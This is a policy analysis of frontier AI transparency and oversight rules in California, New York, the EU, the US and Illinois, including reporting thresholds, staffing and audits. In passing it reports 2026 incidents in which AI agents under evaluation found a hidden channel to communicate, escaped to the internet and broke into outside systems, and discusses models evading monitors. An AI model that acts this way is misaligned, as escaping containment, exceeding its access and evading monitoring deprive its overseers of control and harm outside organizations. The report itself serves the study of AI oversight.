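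Developers may also redact their public documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers therefore get more explanation than investors usually do when a company redacts a contract. But developers don't have to send the state the unredacted text, so the attorney general would have to know enough to ask for it, and the company might resist.

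### How thin a compliant report could be

A developer could probably meet the law's requirement of four summaries with four sentences. The table compares a thin answer on each subject with one that somebody could check. The answers are invented, and all concern the risk that the model will evade its developer's monitoring systems.

| Required summary | Thin answer | Answer someone could check |
|---|---|---|
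| Assessments | We assessed the model under our framework. | We ran 12 tests of evasion, numbered 1 to 12 in our records. |
| Results | We judged the risk to be low. | The model evaded the monitor in 3 of 400 attempts. More than 8 would have delayed its use. |
| Outside evaluators | An external organization took part. | One evaluator had access for two weeks and repeated tests 3 and 7. |
| Other steps | We applied appropriate safeguards. | A person must approve any change the model makes to monitoring code. |

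An official who read the thin answers could learn little more than whether an outside organization took part. The attorney general could argue in court that four such sentences don't amount to summaries, but the law provides little basis for judging them. It encourages but doesn't require disclosures that match the industry's best practice.

Real documents vary similarly in detail. Anthropic has written both a one-sentence verdict on misalignment and an eight-claim argument on the same subject. SB 53 would allow a developer to stop at a verdict and a few supporting sentences, so Anthropic wrote the more detailed argument by choice.

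Reporting more can put a developer at a disadvantage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that model cards differ so much in depth that some models can look safer than others when they aren't. If one company reports that its model evaded its monitor three times, and another reports that it judged the risk "low", a reader may well prefer the second company. This may reverse the result in Grossman's market for apples, where buyers punished the seller who kept quiet.

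The penalties also encourage vagueness. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so each precise promise gives it another way to break the law. Suppose one developer's framework promises to delay any model that evades monitoring in more than 8 of 400 attempts, and another's promises "appropriate safeguards". Both then release models that evaded monitoring in 20 of 400 attempts. The first developer has violated the law, but the second can argue that its safeguards were appropriate. Unless a regulator sets a minimum level of precision, lawyers at both companies have good reason to recommend the second wording.

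The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't correct this, because it exempts a statement "made in good faith" that was "reasonable under the circumstances". To punish a developer for calling a risk low, the state would need to show that no reasonable developer in its position would have said so, which would be very hard without agreed tests.

### What legislators cut

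SB 53 succeeded Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required yearly or other assessments by an outside auditor and let the attorney general request unredacted copies of developers' records. The maximum fine for a model that caused harm would have started at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first offense would have been at least $10 million.

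Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, started again with a narrower one, and legislators then narrowed it further. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's analysis lists the main changes.

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
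| Risk assessments for internal models | Disclosed to the public | Summarized confidentially for the state |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Critical safety incidents | Some counted without actual harm | Several count only if they cause harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

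According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version would also have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded their danger thresholds and whether they could still shut down a model under their control. The final law requires a large developer to explain how it sets thresholds and summarize its results, but neither the framework nor the transparency report has to state whether the company can shut its models down.

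The loss of audits and the smaller maximum fine reinforce each other. At the detection rates in the earlier worked example, the expected fine would fall from about $6.7 million with an auditor and a $10 million maximum to $380,000 with no auditor and a $1 million maximum, about one eighteenth as much. Those detection rates are invented, and the thin answers in the table above would lower the real figure further.

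Moving the internal assessments out of public view is easier to defend, because they concern unreleased models and may describe weaknesses that attackers could use. But the assessments now go to a single state office instead of to journalists and researchers, so the value of the change depends on who works there.

The final law dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, which does more damage than it may seem to. Developers often hire outsiders to attack their models or audit their safeguards. These contractors would be among the most useful informants because they may know that a published summary leaves out an alarming result.

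### Two positions at the Office of Emergency Services

The Office of Emergency Services coordinates California's response to disasters such as fires and earthquakes. Newsom's 2026–27 budget proposed giving it two positions and $618,000 a year for SB 53, according to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The office had about 1,900 positions in total. The same proposal included three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets during evacuations.

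The stated purpose of the AI money was to set up one channel for incident reports and another for the confidential summaries. It didn't include reviewing the summaries. Because of late amendments, the bill's fiscal analysis also left out the office's costs, so legislators voted without that estimate.

If eight large developers each file a summary every three months, the two employees will receive 32 a year, or 16 each. They would have more than 100 working hours for each summary if they did nothing else, so time may not be the main problem. Reviewers at the Securities and Exchange Commission each handle about the same number of filings, and those filings are much longer.

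The employees would have nothing to check the summaries against. The provisions on the office's duties don't give it an explicit power to demand the assessment behind a summary. They require it to review incident reports from developers but not the internal-use summaries, so an employee could file every summary unread and still comply with the law. They also require the office to limit access to the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know".

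Outsiders can't yet tell what happens to the filings. In May 2026, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page with the reporting portal, explained how to submit documents but gave no count of those received. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymized information about the incidents it has reviewed, but the report doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries. The office could add the number of summaries received and the number that led to a question without exposing trade secrets.

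California has more people to punish violations of SB 53 than to detect them. The budget proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for SB 53 at the Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The size and purpose of the budget support that view.

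Skilled readers are also in demand elsewhere. A Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, published in November 2026, lists where some of its contributors have since gone to work. One writer is now at the Office of Emergency Services, which is encouraging for such a small program. Another has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

### A break-in that didn't have to be reported

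The first big test of the incident rules came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that, for the evaluation, OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents found an unintended way to communicate with each other, got onto the internet and coordinated the attack.

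California officials said that the break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
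3. a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
4. a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was hurt, which rules out the first and third. The second requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth comes closest, but a company could say that its agents had exploited a badly built test environment without deceiving anyone, or that the episode didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. The company makes that judgment first because it has the logs.

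Legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm. That was a poor choice for an early-warning system, because regulators most need to hear about near misses. The change would also be hard to defend as a way to save reading time, since a developer can describe an escape in a few pages and two employees could have read many such reports.

A risk like this one belongs in the confidential summaries of internal use. OpenAI may have described it there, but the public can't find out because nobody has published even an outline of the summaries. Either OpenAI warned the state and the warning had no effect that outsiders could see, or its summary was too general to be useful.

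### The suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports the deception allegation.

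The suit doesn't appear to rest on SB 53. The complaint's caption lists two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. California's unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws, so SB 53 could still enter the case that way. Johnson's (2026) detailed account of the allegations, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, doesn't mention SB 53.

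Some of the conduct that Bonta alleges resembles what SB 53 prohibits. The complaint accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 bans misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. But internal policies may include commitments that the framework does not, and a false statement about sandbox security may fall outside the law's narrow definition of "catastrophic risk". The older laws avoid both problems. They also let the attorney general ask a court to order changes, which may matter more to the state than a fine of up to $1 million.

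According to the complaint, OpenAI recently told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public filings had left out that figure, which the state obtained during an investigation that followed a well-publicized attack.

The state says even its investigation produced little detail. According to Bonta, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications containing "high-level descriptions of select security incidents". These are allegations, and a company may have sound reasons to withhold technical details of an attack or to dispute the scope of a subpoena. But if they are accurate, OpenAI chose how much detail to give even to investigators with lawyers and legal power, and an office with two employees and a portal could expect no better.

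The reporting deadlines wouldn't have helped either. By the state's account, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face told the company. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so the rule depends on the developer's monitoring. A developer that monitors poorly discovers fewer incidents and has less to report.

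### New York's faster clock

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It differs from California's law mainly in its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and in the office in charge. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a consensus on published frameworks is emerging among US states.

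A short deadline gets a warning to the state while it can still act, but the first report will contain less. Three days after a break-in, a developer may not know which systems its agents reached. An incomplete first report is acceptable if the developer has to follow up. California lets developers amend their reports but doesn't require it, so a developer can file a vague report and never add to it. Under a better rule, developers would report a few facts within 72 hours and give a full account some weeks later.

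Faster reporting wouldn't have mattered for an incident that the law doesn't cover. The Assembly committee compared the two bills in September 2025 and judged that they defined reportable incidents in similar ways, so New York may face the same arguments about near misses.

The version of the RAISE Act that the committee examined set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the limits fell to $1 million and $3 million. California's fines also fell sharply before its bill reached the governor.

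New York placed its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. This looks like a better place for it than an emergency agency, because bank supervisors are used to handling confidential documents and pressing reluctant companies for more information. But they don't know how to judge a test of whether a model can evade monitoring, so the office would still need to hire people who do. The office is too new for anyone to say whether it has hired them.

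Narayan proposes that New York share confidential AI safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, without passing a new law. Otherwise, California, New York and Illinois (whose law also requires audits) could waste effort by each employing a few people to read similar documents from the same companies.

The benefit depends on whether the states divide the work. In the earlier worked example, one regulator checking an indexed filing had a 38% chance of finding the false claim. If a second office made the same number of checks without knowing which claims the first had chosen, the chance that at least one of them would find it would rise to about 62%. If the two offices split the list, the chance would be 76%. Sharing a four-sentence summary would add very little, because every office would lack the same details.

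Each additional state that receives the files gives thieves another place to steal them from. An existing platform may be safer than email between agencies, but its designers built it for financial records. Reports about how to defeat a powerful model's safeguards might attract more capable attackers than those records do.

### The case for letting developers choose

The best argument for flexible reporting is that the technology changes faster than rules can. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois and, for this reason, concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point. Anthropic made a similar case when it supported SB 53, praising the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the vetoed bill. The company added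 that a legal duty would keep competitors from cutting back on safety disclosures to get ahead.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie study led by Scott Singer, reaches a related conclusion from the government's side. It argues that acting too early could lock in bad policies and waiting could leave people exposed, so a law that gathers evidence is a sensible first step. In this view, developers design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims. The study describes SB 53 as an experiment that can inform other governments, and lists the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

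The argument about speed is convincing for test methods, since a law that named particular tests in 2025 would already look dated. It is much less convincing for the questions a developer must answer, which will still be worth asking in ten years. A fixed list of questions would let developers replace every test and would rule out the thin answers in the table above.

The Carnegie study's account of government checking also fits the aim of SB 53 better than the law's first year. The law requires developers to disclose information, but legislators removed the audits, and the proposed budget paid for little checking. The study acknowledges part of this, calling for stronger outside evaluation and for the government to receive enough information on serious incidents.

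The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations raised more specific objections. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly committee, they opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

- They called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal them.
- They said that a company shouldn't face a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.
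- They objected that a 15-day deadline for incidents doesn't allow for investigations that take longer.
- They argued that the law should follow the danger of the model and not the size of the company, since a small developer could build a risky one.

Theft is a serious worry, particularly for an office with two AI positions, and it is a reason to guard the files well or to let officials read them on the developer's premises. Vague summaries are safer to store only because they contain little that anyone, including the regulator, could use.

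A grace period would be harmless for a late filing or a missing web link, but it would remove the deterrent against hiding a test result, because a developer could leave the result out and add it without penalty if someone noticed. The rules on redacted contracts have the same weakness, since a company that redacts too much usually just has to publish the passage. A law could allow a grace period for errors of form but not for omitted results.

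The complaint about deadlines has less force, since the law lets a developer amend its report as it learns more. The point about company size is a good one, because a developer below the revenue line could train a very capable model and tell the public nothing about its dangers. However, the groups used it to ask for a different law, and a broader law would bring in more filings for the same few readers.

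The industry's position shifted after the break-in. In August 2026 OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had an obvious interest in appearing cooperative then. It may also have preferred new duties that would bind its competitors too, rather than a lawsuit that would bind only OpenAI.

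### What California plans to change

Newsom ordered state agencies that September to prepare new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations appeared on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and widen the duty to report incidents. It could also order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

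If the state set its own standards and required every developer to report the same kinds of results, companies would have much less reason to be vague, because they could no longer lower their legal risk by promising less than their rivals. A wider definition of incidents could also cover escapes like the one in July.

The recommendations would give the state a much harder job, though. Today the Office of Emergency Services mostly has to receive documents. An official who can order a shutdown needs to judge within hours whether a model is dangerous, probably from information that its developer has selected. Two recently signed laws, on independent verifiers and AI auditors, would supply some outside expertise, but the state would still need its own staff to tell a good verifier's report from a careless one.

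## Confidential model reports to the EU AI Office and the US government

The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has several of the powers that California's officials recommend. Its AI Office, which opened in 2024 to help enforce the EU's AI Act, receives confidential safety reports on the most advanced models. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines. The US has no comparable federal law, but a June 2026 executive order lets the federal government get early access to new models if developers agree.

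EU officials usually get a document on the day the developer releases the model, while US officials get the model itself up to 30 days before release.

### What a Model Report contains

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs in this group. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, and most of them have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they will do it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and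 names Meta as the most prominent of them.

The code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report when they put such a model on the market. It must include

- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how it is meant to behave,
- a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risks, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail,
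- the results of the risk assessment, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation,
- the safety and security measures and their limits, and
- any available reports from outside evaluators.

The EU requirement is much harder to satisfy with four sentences than California's law is. Developers must give the conditions under which their justification would fail, which comes close to saying what result would have changed their decision. Readers of system cards often don't get that information. Developers must also send the report unredacted unless national security law prevents it, whereas California lets them withhold the full text until somebody asks for it.

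The random samples let an official see whether the developer graded its tests sensibly, but they are much less useful for finding rare failures. If a model evaded its monitor in 3 of 400 attempts, the chance that five random samples include any of those 3 is under 4%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need 83 for an even chance of seeing one of the evasions. The code also requires developers to supply any sample that materially affects the understanding of a risk, though the developer decides which ones do.

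Signatories also set their own risk tiers, which must be measurable, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and choose most of the tests. They may send the full report up to 15 business days late if an interim version with the justification arrives by the release date. The code doesn't limit a report's length or require a numbered list of claims tied to evidence, so it does more to prevent vagueness than to keep important information from being buried.

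The public gets less information than regulators do. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company that considers its new model as safe as an earlier one may not have to publish a summary.

### The powers behind the reports

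Before August 2026 the AI Office could ask developers for information but could not compel them to answer. Christoph describes three powers it now has, each more severe than the last. It can demand documents. If those are insufficient, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

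According to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that host it. It can have every level of access that the developer's own staff have, and possibly more. It can also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record what its evaluators do, because the developer could otherwise learn the tests and prepare its next model for them.

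One provision directly addresses companies burying important information. When the Commission sends a company its preliminary findings, the company's reply must be brief, clear and well structured, and an annex limits its length. If asked, the company must also justify each claim of confidentiality, or the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. But the length limit applies only to replies in a dispute, after reviewers have already found the problem. A similar limit on the main argument of a Model Report, with the evidence attached separately, would help them earlier.

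The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it also applies to misleading answers and refusals of access. Christoph estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover is more than €9 billion. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million. If hiding a problem were worth €10 million to that developer, a detection probability of about 3.3% would be enough to deter it, provided the Commission imposed the maximum. In the earlier worked example, the vague filing's 5% detection probability would be high enough, but the buried filing's, at less than 1%, would not.

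The powers don't yet cover every model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

### The first requests

The AI Office has said that it prefers "technical compliance dialogues" and will use its formal powers when those aren't enough. But it sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, says the document was less simple than its title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Developers of the most advanced models got extra questions.

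More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to MLex. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv in an interview for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some leading developers didn't receive these questions because the Commission had already been talking to them closely.

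Virkkunen confirmed the requests in two October speeches that the Commission published, one to the scientific panel and one in Dublin. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the Dublin speech, which doesn't name the companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests for information about the summer's break-ins. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, also says the Commission demanded information from the two companies.

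*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies.

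Four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the best-staffed AI regulator covered so far still had to ask how many incidents there had been. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of that attack under the AI Act. The EU therefore did better than California, where officials said the incident didn't have to be reported, but one notification doesn't show whether there were other incidents.

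Part of the explanation is a gap in the Model Reports. A developer must file one when it puts a model on the market, but most of OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased research model. California's quarterly summaries cover internal use, but they lack detail, and the state has no power to test the model. Neither government receives a detailed report on models that developers use only internally.

The Act may not reach those models anyway, because it exempts research and testing before release. Lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the drafters probably had planned trials in mind, not an accidental escape. If the lawyers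 are right, the EU could lack power over a model before release, when the model is most likely to be poorly contained.

### Forty people and a panel of sixty

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* takes these figures from a reply Virkkunen gave to a member of the European Parliament shortly before the new powers began.

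That is more than enough people to read the reports. Suppose ten developers each released three such models a year and updated each report once. The safety unit would receive 60 documents a year, or 1.5 per person. A reviewer at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) handles about 17 filings a year. But checking the reports by running the models takes far longer than reading them, and the same staff also hold the compliance dialogues, write questions to developers and follow up on incidents.

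The EU AI Office has struggled to hire skilled staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff but no head of its safety unit. It advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, but technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Staff must be EU citizens, and hiring takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs. The office planned to add 35 people by the end of that year to reach about 160, but the later figure of "more than 140" suggests that it fell short.

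The Commission took about 19 months to announce a lead scientific adviser after applications closed in December 2024. In late July 2026 it named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, whose job includes supporting the testing of models.

Britain's AI Security Institute had around 250 people by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It can pay above the normal civil service scale and hires nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. At least two members of the AI Office moved there in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair because the British institute enforces no law and its staff can concentrate on testing, but it suggests that the shortage comes partly from the EU's hiring rules as well as from the small number of qualified people.

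Outside estimates of how many people the office needs are considerably higher. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

The scientific panel could fill part of the gap. It has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting shortly before the powers took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel can alert the AI Office to a risk, and the Commission can appoint its members directly to evaluate a model. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but people who understand frontier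 models have often worked for the companies that make them. Christoph thinks the pool of qualified independent evaluators is even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

The office has also opened a confidential whistleblower channel for people who work with a developer, including those who aren't its employees. California's protections leave out contractors. A good tip could save a small office weeks of searching, because staff would know which claim to check.

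### The American arrangement

The June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. Although the order disclaims any licensing requirement, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

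On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

Lawfare's description is persuasive about how developers will behave. A company that has watched a rival lose its best products for almost three weeks is unlikely to treat an invitation to share its next model as optional. But a normal license comes with published criteria, a decision deadline and a way to appeal. The FDA, for instance, tells an unsuccessful applicant what to fix. If US officials can stop a release without saying what would satisfy them, developers have the burdens of licensing with little of its predictability.

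Every regime discussed so far depends on how precisely the developer describes its model. Early access avoids this problem because testers can examine the model themselves. If a developer writes that the risk of misuse is "low", a tester can try to misuse the model and see what happens. A vague filing therefore no longer lowers the chance that a check exposes a false claim, as it did in the earlier worked example.

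Testers would miss a lot if they had only the model, though. Thirty days is about 21 working days, so a team of ten would have about 210 person-days to test a model that its developer may have tested for months. The team wouldn't learn from the model how the developer's monitoring failed last spring, or which results the developer left out of its system card. The model might also detect that it was being tested. A developer's Model Report would show the testers where to look, and their access would let them check its claims, so the two channels would work much better together than alone.

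The main civilian body for this kind of testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it made voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. It has been much smaller than its British counterpart. But testing dangerous capabilities also requires specialists in weapons and cyberattacks, whom the government employs in other departments, so how much testing the United States can do depends on more than the center's headcount.

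Outsiders can't find out how the work is going. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A government might have good reason to hide which attacks it tried on a model, but it has much less reason to hide how many models it tested, how long the tests took, or what rules it applied.

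### How each channel does on the test

| | EU Model Reports | US voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the detail? | The AI Office's safety unit, with over 40 staff, and experts it appoints | Government testers, in numbers outsiders don't know |
| Can they tell true from false? | Partly, from samples and, after a formal decision, from the model itself | Partly, from the model itself |
| What follows from a finding? | Further questions, evaluation, orders, recall and fines of up to 3% of turnover | Pressure to limit or withdraw the model |
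| Can outsiders see it? | The rules and some requests, but not the reports or replies | Very little |

The EU has the better channel on paper and arguably on three of the four questions. Its advantage on consequences is the least certain. By early December 2026 the Commission had sent requests but had announced no fine, forced evaluation or recall. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that a recall was possible in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The new rules also let the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens proceedings, but nobody knows yet whether it would do so against a popular model.

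The United States has shown that it can take a model off the market quickly. Speed matters when a model is dangerous, and a European case that took a year would end after the developer had replaced the model. But when nobody can see the criteria for an action, other developers learn only to stay on good terms with the officials, not which safeguard to improve. Nobody can tell whether the officials were right to withdraw the models in June or to let them return in July, either.

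In both channels, companies choose part of what they hand over. In the EU, the developer decides what the Model Report emphasizes. In an open letter, three nonprofits, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament call first for full enforcement of the EU's rules. They then argue, in Uuk's summary, that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, so the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. This is reasonable. The Commission already has the legal access and needs people to use it.

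### What secrecy buys and what it costs

The strongest reason to keep these reports confidential is security. A good Model Report describes how testers got around a model's safeguards, and an attacker could follow the same steps. More thorough reports carry more risk, since the details a regulator needs to check a claim would often help a thief too. The AI Office holds reports from many leading developers, so one successful break-in could expose all of them. Keeping the reports from the public therefore isn't enough unless the office protects them at least as well as the developers do.

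The argument that confidentiality encourages candor is weaker. A company might admit doubts to an official that it would never publish, and this may well happen in the compliance dialogues. But the official who reads a Model Report works for the body that can fine the company over it, so a careful lawyer will treat that official as more dangerous than a journalist. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily sent confidential documents after their incidents, and the AI Office still found them insufficient. Drug companies send the FDA unflattering trial data mostly because they can't sell the drug otherwise.

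Trade secrets also deserve protection, but only the passages that contain them should be withheld. A company's training method may be valuable to competitors, but the number of times its model evaded a monitor usually isn't. Under the implementing act, the Commission can require a company to publish a short description of each passage it blacks out and to keep the remaining text intelligible. It could ask for the same in the published summaries, where readers currently cannot see how much is missing.

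The drawback of confidential reports is the loss of outside readers, though they would add only a little to detection if they could see just a summary. Suppose the AI Office has a 38% chance of finding a false claim, as in the earlier example with a key-claim index. Suppose also that outside readers examine every claim in the public summary but have only a 10% chance of exposing the false one, because they can't open the evidence. Together they would find it about 44% of the time. Letting a few vetted researchers read the full file would help far more, provided they checked claims that the office hadn't.

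Outsiders matter more for watching the regulator. The public version of a Model Report could look better than the full file for years, as happened with antidepressants, and nobody outside the Commission could tell. Regulators also tend to keep more secret than they need to. When journalists asked in September which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU, the Commission wouldn't comment, according to Cornelißen, though that is hardly a trade secret.

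Officials could publish some figures without helping an attacker or a competitor. The simple counts suggested earlier for Form PF, the confidential report that hedge funds file, would suit both the EU and US reports. EU officials could also publish the date each report arrived, so that anyone could see whether a developer had used the 15-day delay.

The AI Office could also compare the full Model Report it has from each developer with the public summary and system card, and ask the developer to explain any result that the public version leaves out or softens. This would need little equipment and no new law, and would take a few days per model. It would catch the kind of selective reporting that took outside researchers years to uncover in drug trials.

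## Outside verification of frontier AI developers

The European Commission has staff who could compare a developer's public claims with its full file. Illinois gives a similar job to auditors that developers hire. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

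### What an Illinois auditor checks

Most of SB 315 repeats California's SB 53, including the $500 million revenue line for large developers and the required summaries of risk assessments. The main addition is that each large developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the first chamber passed, shows how much that part contains. The auditor would check whether the developer

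- published a framework on ten required subjects and followed it,
- published a report with each new model,
- sent the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and
- avoided false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The duty to report safety incidents is in a different part of the law, so the audit doesn't have to cover it. An auditor could give a clean report to a developer that had failed to report an escaped model.

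The auditor can see everything "reasonably necessary" for the work, including the full text of documents that the developer published in redacted form. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect against theft, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputed.

The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material departures and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority, and describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

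### Why a vague framework is easy to pass

The developer writes the framework it is audited against, so it largely sets its own standard. Audits, like California's fines, therefore favor developers that make vague promises. If a company promised only "appropriate safeguards", even an honest expert with full access would probably have to report that it had kept its promise.

The ban on misleading statements gives auditors one way around this. If a developer rates a risk as low in its public summary but its internal records show that the model often evaded monitoring, the auditor can report the contradiction. Audits will probably be most useful here, since the auditor can see both the summary and the records. But the ban has the same good-faith exemption as California's, and the law doesn't explicitly require auditors to compare the two.

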